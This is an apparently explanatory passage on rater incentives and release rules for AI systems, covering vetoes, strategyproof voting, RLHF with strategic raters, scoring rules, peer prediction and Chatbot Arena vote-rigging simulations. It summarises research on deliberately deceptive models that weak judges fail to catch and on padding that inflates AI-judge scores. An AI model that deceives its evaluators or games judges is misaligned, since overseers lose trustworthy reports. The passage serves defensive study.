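|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 11.1% | 5.8% |
| 9 | almost 0% | 13.2% | 2.0% |

When experts vote strategically, giving more of them a veto leads to more bad releases, because each expert relies more on the others. The veto also blocks about 37% of fit systems at all three panel sizes. Under majority rule, honest voting is an equilibrium in this example, and the two kinds of error are equally common.

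The case against vetoes depends on how cautious the experts are. If they want to be 90% sure that a system is fit before releasing it, a panel of five with vetoes releases about 0.5% of unfit systems, which is 14 times the rate under honest voting but still very low. The case is strongest when experts consider releasing an unfit system and blocking a fit one equally bad. A developer who introduces a veto has probably chosen experts who consider releasing an unfit system worse.

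The calculation also leaves out discussion and blame. Experts who talk before voting can share their doubts directly, so nobody has to infer them from an imagined vote. An expert who expects to be personally blamed for a harmful release has a reason to veto even when the others' approval is reassuring. In practice, each expert's findings and reasons should be collected before anyone votes, and experts should be told clearly that the developer wants their own assessment.

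A veto is also risky if one expert has a stake in the outcome, because that expert alone can block any system. Requiring unanimous approval doesn't protect the developer from a panel in which everyone has the same stake. *When consensus acquits* argues that an honest panel and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when they are unanimous, so the best rule may trust a verdict with some dissent more than a unanimous one.

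The panel of five shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the launch team controls the whole panel. A controlled panel approves unanimously whether or not the system is fit, while an honest panel votes on its opinions. A four-to-one vote in favour then makes it 98% likely that the system is fit, but a unanimous vote makes it only 80% likely, because a controlled panel is always unanimous and an honest panel unanimously approves only a third of fit systems. Treating unanimity as suspicious works only if the launch team doesn't expect it, since the team could otherwise arrange a dissenting vote.

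### Strategyproof rules

A release rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that, among voting rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance, only a dictatorship is strategyproof, meaning a rule under which one particular voter's favourite always wins. The theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking and that at least three options can win.

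The theorem applies when a developer lets raters choose among three versions of a model, and a rater whose favourite has no chance may do better by voting for a second choice. It doesn't apply when the only options are to release a system or hold it back. Majority voting is then strategyproof, since voting against one's preferred option can never improve its chances.

In a laboratory experiment with three options, reported in *Information and strategic voting*, people voted for their second choice more often when they knew how the other voters' preferences were distributed. The share doing so rose from 4.9% to 16.9% when the second choice was worth relatively little, and from 19.2% to 24.5% when it was worth more. Most people voted for their favourite in every condition, so not everyone who can manipulate a vote will do so. Developers can probably reduce manipulation by hiding interim scores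 from raters, but Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, warn that it is often impossible to guarantee that voters stay ignorant.

Restricting the preferences voters can hold avoids the theorem's conclusion. In 1980, Hervé Moulin studied choices along a line, such as the share of users who get a system. He assumed single-peaked preferences, meaning each voter has one ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it on either side. If voters report their ideal points and the rule picks the median, nobody gains by lying.

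Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three raters score a chatbot's response out of 10. Two honestly give it a 6 and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third rater reports a 3, the mean is 5, but reporting a 0 lowers it to 4. The median is 6 either way. A rater below the median can move it only by reporting a number above it, which makes the result worse for them. With an even number of raters, averaging the two middle ratings can let one of those raters pull the result their way, so the rule should specify in advance which of the two counts.

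Comparing a median with a fixed bar amounts to holding a majority vote, in which each rater votes for release if their acceptance rate reaches the bar. A developer who wants a stricter test can use a different fixed position in the order, such as the second-lowest rate, which is also strategyproof under Moulin's conditions. In the invented pool, these are the combined scores when one expert lies in either direction:

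| Rule | All honest | One expert rejects everything | One expert accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 78.7%, release | 71.75%, hold back | 81.75%, release |
| Median | 81%, release | 81%, release | 81%, release |
| Second-lowest | 69.5%, hold back | 69.5%, hold back | 81%, release |
| Lowest | 69.5%, hold back | 0%, hold back | 69.5%, hold back |

Using the second-lowest rate gives the right decision if everyone is honest, and a single hostile rater can't block a good model. But one expert who wants the launch can get the flawed model released. Using the lowest rate prevents that but lets any single rater block a release. The median is the hardest to manipulate, but it gives the wrong answer in all three columns.

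The second-lowest rule is strategyproof, but one expert still changed the verdict under it because that expert's preferences don't meet Moulin's condition. The condition is that raters want the combined score to be as close as possible to their honest rating. An expert who honestly accepts 69.5% of answers but wants the model released would prefer any score above 75%. Strategyproof rules give people no reason to misstate what they want, but they don't stop someone who wants a launch from claiming that the model is good.

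### Strategic raters in RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to training. In its setup, each of k raters compares pairs of outputs, and the developer uses the choices to estimate how much each rater values different features of an answer. The developer then trains the model to maximise the raters' average satisfaction, or welfare. Raters may choose as if they had different values if the trained model would then suit them better.

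A two-rater case in their proofs shows how easily a rater can gain by misreporting preferences. Suppose the first rater values only accuracy and the second only warmth. A balanced style of answer scores 0.5 on both, while an accurate but cold style scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the balanced style wins by 1.0 to 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, the balanced style's apparent total falls to 0.5, below the cold style's 0.75, so training produces the cold style. The first rater's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to zero.

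Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single strategic rater can destroy almost all of the attainable welfare under one existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises a cautious estimate of average satisfaction. In their example, the strategic rater pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. That feature accompanies an output that the strategic rater likes very slightly and that gives the others nothing. This is a rather special worst case, because the other raters' mild preferences together only just match the strongest preference that one rater can claim. If they all cared as strongly as the method allows, one dishonest rater among ten couldn't outweigh them.

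With k raters, any strategyproof training method attains at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, so a strategyproof method that doesn't use chance must either always follow one rater or choose between only two options. If the method always follows a rater who slightly prefers output A to output B, while the other nine want B and get nothing from A, it delivers about a tenth of the welfare that B would. The limit still applies if the method chooses at random among such rules. Raters who mostly agree would lose far less, since following any one of them would suit the rest.

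To get around the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption: the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others, across its full range. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then works as follows:

1. Estimate each rater's weight on every feature from that rater's comparisons, using maximum likelihood (the "MLEs" in the name).
2. Put a range of uncertainty around each rater's estimates.
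3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, allowing for every combination of values within those ranges.
4. Train the model whose worst result across the possible medians is best.

If the developer knew every rater's reported weights exactly, this would be a majority vote on each feature. Training would push a feature as high as possible if its median weight was positive and as low as possible if it was negative. A rater who likes warmth would then gain nothing by hiding or exaggerating that preference.

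Estimation errors can flip the sign of a median, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. The most a rater can gain by misreporting is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Quadrupling the comparisons therefore halves the possible gain. The guarantee also requires each rater's comparisons to cover the whole range of behaviour that training could produce, because a lie might steer the model anywhere in that range.

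Kleine Buening and colleagues limit the method's loss of welfare to roughly

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. Going from 10 raters to 40 would require 16 times as many comparisons from each rater just to keep the second term where it was.

The first term relies on a lemma that can fail for mixed pools. According to the lemma, the median of the raters' weights approaches the average as the number of raters grows. It assumes only that raters are independent draws from a distribution without extreme outliers, which isn't enough. Suppose that 80% of raters are crowd workers who slightly like a confident tone, with a weight of 0.2, and 20% are experts who strongly dislike it, with a weight of −1. The average weight is −0.04, so a less confident model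 would increase welfare. But the median is 0.2, so the method makes the model as confident as possible. Adding raters in the same proportions doesn't close the gap. The welfare guarantee needs a further condition, such as preferences that are spread symmetrically around their average, which a pool with a large lenient group and a small strict one doesn't satisfy. The result that raters gain little by lying doesn't depend on the lemma.

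Another option is to charge raters for their influence. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) model raters who want the combined opinion to be close to their own. Each rater assigns probabilities to several answers instead of choosing one, and the developer charges raters so that reporting honestly is their best choice. This method can preserve information about how strongly people feel, which a median discards, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

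### From training to a release decision

Raters can exaggerate to move a mean score just as they can to move a trained model, so the weakness of averages also applies to release decisions. The trick with an irrelevant feature applies only if raters score several criteria. If the developer adds up scores for accuracy, completeness and tone, a rater who dislikes the tone can also mark the system down for accuracy. A single accept-or-reject rating doesn't allow this, though raters can still reject answers they consider sound.

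The 1/k limit doesn't apply to a choice between releasing a system and holding it back, because its proof needs at least three options. It is relevant if raters choose among several versions and may rank them in any order. Majority voting on a single release is strategyproof, but it ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose, so protecting a small group that the system insults still requires a separate threshold.

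Ratings also serve different purposes in training and release. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population whose preferences the model should satisfy, so the developer needs to learn what those raters want. When the release decision is about accuracy, the developer needs to know what the raters have noticed. If a worker who fears replacement votes to hold back a sound system, a strategyproof vote will faithfully record a real preference, but the developer will learn nothing from it about whether the system's answers are right.

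## Paying raters to report honestly

A release rule can limit the effect of a dishonest rating. A developer can also try to discourage lying by tying raters' pay to how accurate their ratings turn out to be. This is easiest when the correct rating becomes known later. It's harder for ratings of a chatbot's answers, because nobody may ever find out for certain whether an answer that raters accepted was right.

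### Scoring a probability

Suppose the developer asks an expert how likely a system is to cause serious harm in its first month. Let r be the reported probability, and let x be 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Under the quadratic rule, the developer pays

pay = $10 × (1 − (x − r)²)

An expert who believes the probability is p expects to earn

$10 × (1 − p(1 − p) − (p − r)²)

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals p, so an honest report earns the most. A payment with this property is a proper scoring rule. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a flat fee of $5 also meets the definition, but it gives the expert no reason to be accurate. Developers need a strictly proper rule, under which every dishonest report earns less than the honest one.

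There is roughly one such rule for every strictly convex function, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). All of them reward honesty, but they differ in how much work they encourage. In the invented example, raters are paid up to $1 per answer for reporting the probability that it is flawed. A rater who reports 30% without reading the answer can expect 79 cents, while an expert who reads it and reports honestly can expect 94 cents. If reading takes ten minutes and the expert's time is worth $60 an hour, the top payment has to rise to about $67 per answer before reading is worthwhile.

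The quadratic rule gives an expert little reason to report honestly when their belief is close to the release threshold. Suppose the expert believes the chance of harm is 10%, and the developer releases the system only if the report is 8% or less. An honest report earns $9.10 on average. Reporting 8% earns $10 × 0.02² less, which is 0.4 cents, so an expert who would gain even one cent from the release does better by lying. To outweigh a $100 interest in the release, the developer would have to raise the top payment from $10 to $250,000. The expert loses even less by lying if their belief is closer to the threshold.

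A different proper rule can strengthen the incentive to be honest with the same $10. An expert who reports more than 8% receives $10 if harm occurs and nothing otherwise, while an expert who reports 8% or less receives 80 cents either way. An expert who believes the chance of harm is 10% can expect $1.00 on average from reporting honestly and 80 cents from lying, so lying costs 50 times as much as under the quadratic rule. But the developer learns only whether the expert's belief is above 8%.

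But that bet has a practical flaw because a report above 8% stops the release, so nobody sees whether the system would have caused harm.

### When the decision hides the outcome

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in 2010 for decision makers who pick the option with the best forecast from an expert. It also affects decision markets, in which experts take turns forecasting the result of each option before someone chooses one.

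In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager hiring one of two software developers, A and B. The market puts A's chance of finishing on time at 60% and B's at 80%. One expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. The market pays for improving a forecast, and the expert can improve only A's, so the expert can earn something only if the manager hires A. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert pretends that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for improving A's forecast. The expert doesn't care who gets the job, so the only reason to lie comes from the payment scheme.

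The fix is fairly simple when there is one expert and the only choice is whether to release or hold back. Suppose the developer pays by the quadratic rule after a release and pays a fixed fee otherwise. A fee of zero would push an expert who believes the risk is 10% to report 8%, and a fee of $10 would push everyone to report a high risk. The right fee is $9.26, which is what an expert who believes the risk is exactly 8% would expect to earn from a release. The expert who believes it is 10% would then expect to lose about 17 cents by reporting 8%. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a decision maker who asks one expert to recommend an option can set the payments so that the expert recommends the one the decision maker would prefer.

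The fee is the same for a report of 9% as for one of 90%, so it doesn't reward accuracy above the bar. An expert can also collect it without doing any work.

If the developer wants experts to have a reason to report every forecast honestly, or if several experts take part in a market, it has to leave the decision partly to chance. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can be strictly proper, meaning that only honest forecasts maximize an expert's expected score, only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. The developer then divides each expert's score by the probability that the chosen option had of being selected. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who marks one question per exam. Students will neglect the questions that are rarely marked unless those questions count for correspondingly more.

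Suppose the developer has a 1% chance of releasing a system even when it is forecast to fail. If that release happens, a $10 score is divided by 0.01 and becomes a $1,000 payment. As the probability shrinks, the largest possible payment grows without limit. Experts don't need to know the exact decision rule, as *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes, but they must trust that every option has a chance of being chosen.

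It would be very hard to defend giving a system that experts consider dangerous a 1% chance of release just to keep raters honest. A small trial is more reasonable. Google's live experiments on about 0.1% of people, for example, produce some results whatever Google later decides. The experts would then have to forecast the trial's results, which may not include harms that are rare or appear only after wide use.

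### When the rater gains from the decision

Randomised decisions don't help if the expert wants the release for other reasons. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who asks a forecaster about rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. In Boutilier's solution, the mayor pays by a proper scoring rule and deducts whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's choice:

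payment = score − the expert's own gain from the decision

If a release is worth $100 to an expert, the developer deducts $100 from the expert's payment after a release. The payment and the private gain then add up to the score alone, so the expert again does best by reporting honestly. Adding $100 after a decision to hold back has the same effect on incentives. The expert doesn't need to know the release rule beforehand, as long as they can check afterwards whether the developer released the system.

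But the developer has to know the expert's stake very precisely. Suppose the developer estimates it at $95 when it is actually $100. If the top payment under the quadratic rule is $10, the $5 difference is enough to make an expert who believes the chance of harm is 78% report 8%. With a top payment of $10,000, only experts who believe the chance is below about 10.2% would report 8%. Boutilier proves that if the developer knows each gain or loss to within a range of δ, an expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The limit falls to δ if the developer always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle.

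Raters are most tempted to misreport at the bar, but a slightly wrong report there does little damage if the developer has set the bar where releasing and holding back are about equally good. Boutilier therefore suggests making the scoring rule steepest around the bar, as the $10 bet does.

Experts can profit by misstating how much they stand to gain, so asking them isn't a reliable way to set the deduction. A rater who fears losing a job may also have more at stake than any developer would pay. Boutilier recommends choosing experts whose interest in the decision is small or matches the decision maker's. Keeping the release rule secret weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it. Removing the stake is simpler where possible, for example by having someone other than the audited firm pay the auditor.

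| Remedy | What the developer must know | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised decision | the probability of each option, and the result of the one chosen | raters don't care which option wins |
| Compensation | each rater's gain or loss from each decision | the outcome becomes visible whatever the decision |

A release decision can easily break both assumptions in the last column.

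### Paying for agreement

When there is no outcome to check, a developer can compare raters with one another, but paying them simply for agreeing can discourage honest reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) gives the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience with the seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so if the buyer is paid for agreeing, the bad experience goes unreported.

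In a mixed pool, this scheme pays experts less for reporting mistakes that crowd workers miss. In the invented example, an expert who rejects a flawed answer has a 40% chance of matching a random crowd worker, compared with 60% for accepting it. Because the expert can't be sure that the answer is flawed, the odds are slightly worse, at 37% for rejecting and 63% for accepting.

If raters are paid for matching another rater, an expert can earn more by accepting every answer without reading it. An honest expert matches a crowd worker on 72.8% of all answers, whereas an expert who accepts everything matches on 81%. Crowd workers have the same incentive, since when one of them thinks an answer is flawed, 71% of the others accept it. If only the two experts accept everything, the pool's mean acceptance rises from 78.7% to 84.8%. If all raters do, it reaches 100% and the developer sees perfect agreement.

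More experts would help. If the developer compares each expert with a random member of the rest of the pool, and the others are honest, an expert can expect to earn more by rejecting an apparently flawed answer once at least four of the ten raters are experts. Comparing experts only with each other solves the problem in any pool, but if there are only two, each would know whose ratings to match.

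### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues propose paying raters for prediction instead of agreement. The developer converts a rater's report into a forecast of what a second rater will say, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Raters only have to rate, because the developer calculates the forecasts.

In the invented example, an expert's "accept" becomes a forecast that a crowd worker will accept the answer with a probability of 88.7%, and a "reject" becomes a forecast of 63.4%. Suppose the top payment is $1 under the quadratic rule, and the expert thinks an answer is flawed. The payments work out as follows:

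- honest rejection: 1 − 0.634 × 0.366 = 76.8 cents
- false acceptance: 76.8 cents − (0.887 − 0.634)² = 70.4 cents

The expert can now reject the answer without losing money, even though the crowd worker will probably accept it. Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this scheme.

The proof requires the developer to know how common each quality level is and how raters tend to judge it, and raters must share those beliefs. This is hard to satisfy because the beliefs, like measured error rates, go out of date when the system changes. With the more persuasive version of the invented model, an expert who finds a flaw expects a crowd worker to accept the answer 81% of the time. That is closer to the old forecast for "accept" than the one for "reject", so the expert earns more by falsely reporting "accept".

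Honesty isn't the only equilibrium, either. If every crowd worker accepts everything, an expert who does the same earns almost 99 cents per answer, compared with an average of 86 cents when everyone is honest.

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a payment mechanism for raters who each judge several items. It pays two raters when they agree on an item both have judged, and subtracts a payment when their ratings of two different items agree. On average, an honest rater earns observed agreement minus chance agreement, which is the numerator of Cohen's kappa. A rater who accepts every item earns nothing on average, because the matches on different items cancel the matches on shared ones.

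These are the expected payments per answer for an expert who thinks an answer is flawed and whose peer is an honest crowd worker:

| Scheme, with $1 at stake | Reject honestly | Accept anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for agreement | 37 cents | 63 cents |
| Peer prediction, quadratic rule | 77 cents | 70 cents |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 18 cents | −18 cents |

A developer using Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism doesn't need to know the raters' error rates. But the mechanism assumes that the items are of a similar kind, that each rater approaches every item in the same way, and that two raters' honest judgements are positively correlated.

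Requiring exact matches is too strict on a five-point scale, where a harsh rater may regularly give a 2 to items that a lenient rater gives a 4. The correlated-agreement mechanism, which Victor Shnayder and colleagues published in 2016, counts two ratings as a match if they occur together on the same item more often than they would by chance. The developer can use the ratings themselves to estimate which combinations qualify. No combination of strategies then earns raters more than honest reporting, and they earn less if they rate without looking at the items. In a mixed pool, the developer needs separate estimates for crowd-crowd, expert-expert and crowd-expert pairs, which takes many more shared items than a single estimate for the whole pool.

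Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks raters for an extra piece of information instead. As MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* describes it, the method uses respondents' predictions of how other respondents will answer. A rating scores well if it is more common than the raters predicted:

score = ln (actual share giving the rating / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, and raters also earn points for accurate predictions. Suppose a large pool has the same mix as the invented one, and everyone knows the error rates. Half of the pool rejects a flawed answer, but the average predicted rejection rate is only 26%. Raters who reject the answer score ln(0.50/0.26), or 0.65, while those who accept it score −0.35. An expert who sees the flaw therefore gains by reporting it, because rejection is more common than the pool predicted.

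The method works even if the developer doesn't know raters' prior beliefs, but the raters have to share those beliefs, and raters who give the same rating have to draw the same conclusions about everyone else. A pool of experts and crowd workers may well not meet these conditions. The method also needs a large pool, and raters have to make a prediction for every item.

All of these mechanisms work poorly when an expert knows more than the rating conveys. In the earlier variant of the example, some flawed answers fool every crowd worker. An expert who finds the mistake in such an answer and can tell that it is well hidden knows that the crowd worker will accept the answer. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, the expert then earns 19 cents by accepting it too and loses 19 cents by rejecting it. The expert would therefore report obvious mistakes but not the hidden ones, which the developer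 most needs to hear about. So the developer should compare experts with experts wherever a mistake is hard to see, even though the two may know each other.

Peer prediction also does little to stop a rater who cares about the release decision from misreporting. In the invented pool, one expert can block the model by rejecting about 38 extra answers in every hundred. With the quadratic payments above, that costs the expert less than $2.50 per hundred answers. The payments can persuade an indifferent rater to read the answers and report what they find, but they won't deter a worker who expects to lose a job to the system.

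### Tests with people

Experiments with human raters give these schemes mixed support. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen paid online workers to analyse a website's content under a range of schemes. Workers were more accurate under schemes that combined money with a prompt to think about their peers' answers, one of which used Prelec's idea. Most of the other schemes had little effect. The prompt may have helped by making workers think harder, whether or not they understood how the payment worked.

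Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the serum in several studies, mainly by asking people which items they recognised. Some of the items didn't exist, and people falsely claimed to recognise fewer of these when the serum determined their pay. But saying whether a name is familiar takes only a second, so the result may not hold for ratings that take much longer, such as checking a tax answer.

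*Trick or Treat* (2014), by Xi Alice Gao and colleagues, tested peer prediction in a repeated online game where each participant received a private signal and was asked to report it. When peer prediction set their pay, many learned to coordinate on reports that had nothing to do with their signals, even in versions where this paid less than honesty. When the pay was fixed, most people told the truth. Participants could see how their reports paid off round after round, which raters who work alone usually can't, so coordination would probably be slower in a real evaluation. But the experiment is a good reason to test a payment scheme against a flat fee before adopting it.

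None of the three studies paired experts with crowd workers, so estimates of how much experts would hold back when paid for agreement still rest on calculation. Professional pride might keep many of them honest.

### Tests with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models that answer questions. A separate model, which can be much weaker, predicts one model's answer with and without seeing another's. The model whose answer it sees earns

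ln P(the other answer, given this one) − ln P(the other answer)

An informative answer makes the other answers easier to predict, so it scores higher than a misleading one. Qiu and colleagues used this score to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious training had made less truthful. Retraining recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. By contrast, language models that judged answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size.

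The theory behind the method assumes either that all the models share the same prior beliefs, or that the pool is large and every member comes from the same varied population. Two experts among eight crowd workers meet neither condition. Training also pushes a model towards higher scores, whereas a human rater can ignore a small payment if a larger interest outweighs it. The experiments are encouraging for checking AI outputs, but they don't show how people would respond to the same payments.

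In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues tested automatic scores for peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Scores from language models acting as judges correlated strongly with human ratings, but changes that added no relevant information could raise them. Measures based on how much one text reveals about another were considerably harder to manipulate. A developer who replaces some human raters with an AI judge because the two agree on past outputs should also test whether additions with no relevant information raise the judge's score.

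## Simulated and observed manipulation of rating platforms

Payment schemes can't discourage dishonest ratings on a platform that doesn't pay its raters. Chatbot Arena (since renamed LMArena, then Arena) relies on unpaid visitors to vote between models' answers, and X's fact-checking programme, Community Notes, also relies on volunteers. Both have published enough data for researchers to simulate how many dishonest raters it would take to change the results.

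### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two randomly chosen models. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, which gives each model a score R such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to winning 64% of the time.

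The best models have very similar scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model beat the 20th-place model only 58% of the time. That corresponds to a lead of about 56 points, or an average of about 3 points per place. A model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance can easily move it a few places. Adversarial raters in the STABLEVAL simulations distorted scores but barely changed the ranking, whereas small errors do change the ranking when scores are this close.

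Developers value a high ranking because, as Hays and colleagues note, customers and investors treat it as credible evidence of quality. Developers also use the site to test unreleased versions of their models, although release doesn't formally depend on the leaderboard.

### Simulated vote-rigging

Someone who wants to promote a particular model has to recognise its answers, because the site hides the models' names until after the vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, found that an attacker could do this with more than 95% accuracy for most models. The researchers then added dishonest votes to an offline copy of the leaderboard. They counted both votes and comparisons, because an attacker who votes only when the target model appears has to see many comparisons without it.

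| Change in rank | Votes the model already had | Dishonest votes needed | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd down to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The researchers write that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their results include exceptions. For example, pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125 votes, probably because it already had many honest votes. Models near the bottom had few votes and were much easier to move.

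Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can shift a target model's rank by voting in comparisons between other models, because the site fits all the scores together. Using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, they simulated attackers who cast 20,000 extra votes, a little over 1% of the total. Attackers who voted only in comparisons that included the target model raised it by an average of 4 places, while those who voted in every comparison raised it by about 10.

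Min and colleagues also report that a few hundred votes can improve a model's rank, but the large gains came from runs with 20,000 votes. Those runs were idealised, because the attackers always knew which models they were comparing and nobody else was voting. The results held up fairly well when Min and colleagues relaxed these conditions one at a time. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by about one place. When the attackers couldn't identify the models in half of the comparisons, the more efficient strategies still gained 4 to 6 places.

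In a more realistic test, the attackers had to identify the models from their answers. They raised four models by an average of 3 to 5 places, depending on whether they had access to past votes. But the test leaderboard had only 25 models and about 23,000 votes, so its rankings were easier to change than those on the real one.

### Defences and known cases

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that an attack on Chatbot Arena would cost about $440 if the site had no defences. It has always had some, so a real attack would cost more. The researchers told the site's developers about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with them on countermeasures. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. It was adding logins and another test to block bots.

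Limits on each account make an attack more expensive. If the platform allowed 50 comparisons per account, an attacker would need 900 accounts to move the second-placed model to first. Rejecting previously used prompts would add about $2.20 per comparison, or $99,000 for the same attack. This defence would be less effective against developers, who may have other ways to recognise their own models' answers.

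A platform can also look for users whose votes differ from the usual pattern. In simulations, this method caught attackers who voted at random on the models they weren't targeting, but missed those who followed the public ranking. The researchers propose publishing slightly altered scores, so that users who vote according to them stand out. Larger alterations make attackers easier to detect but make the published ranking less accurate.

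Min and colleagues tested a filter that ignores votes in which a strong favourite loses. At the strictest setting, which covered any favourite with more than a 70% chance of winning, the most efficient manipulation strategies still gained 6 or 7 places. The filter also discards honest votes. If one model really wins 75% of its comparisons with another, the filter removes the other 25%, which makes the weaker model look worse than it is. The filter would also make it harder for an underrated model to rise.

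These simulations show how far a given number of dishonest votes could move the ranking, but not how often anyone casts such votes. In January 2025 Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, and neither of the two studies reports a confirmed case of coordinated voting. This is only weak evidence that no manipulation has happened, because the simulated attackers who copied the public ranking went undetected.

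### Choosing the best of many versions

Even when every voter is honest, a developer can gain an advantage by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers acknowledge that they work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the leaderboard.

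The advantage comes from noise. If all 27 variants were equally good, the highest scorer would land, on average, about two standard errors above its true level. A release rule has the same weakness. Suppose the developer in the invented example tests 27 versions, and the pool would accept 70% of each version's answers in the long run. With 100 ratings each, any one version has about a 16% chance of reaching the 75% bar, but there is a 99% chance that at least one will. The top score would average about 79%. The developer can largely solve this by collecting new ratings of the winner and ignoring the old ones, which returns the winner's chance of passing to about 16%.

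LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that repeated testing gives only a small advantage. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes arrive. It also points out that Singh and colleagues based their figure of more than 100 points on a simulation with an arbitrary amount of noise. That criticism is fair, but with the spacing that Hays and colleagues report, 11 points is still worth nearly four places near the top.

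Singh and colleagues call the practice an unstated policy that benefits a few preferred developers. LMArena replies that its rules for unreleased models have been public since March 2024 and that any developer can submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, so the earlier rules apparently hadn't made this clear. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Some were probably experiments for the study, since the researchers submitted private variants to measure the effect.

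A separate dispute concerns data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. Developers can use this data to train models that suit the site's voters. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this test consists of 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge. The experiment therefore shows that the data helps with similar questions, but it doesn't show how many places in the ranking a model would gain with human voters.

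Singh and colleagues recommended that the platform publish every result, including those of private variants, and limit the number of private variants. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena still shares private results only with the developer, who can withdraw a model during testing, and limits the number of variants only by the site's capacity (LMArena, 2025). The platform did start a public list of retired models. It also marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

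The new votes help most if they replace the old ones, but the policy doesn't specify whether they do. If a model kept 3,000 votes from private testing and gained 2,000 new ones, an 11-point advantage would shrink only to about 7 points.

### Entering the same model more than once

Collecting new votes doesn't help when a developer publicly releases several nearly identical models, because each one gets its own chance at a lucky score. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting identical copies of a model, which scored 1069 and 1054. The difference is within the margin of error, as LMArena says, but according to Hays and colleagues, the leaderboard doesn't allow ties, so the luckier copy still ranks higher.

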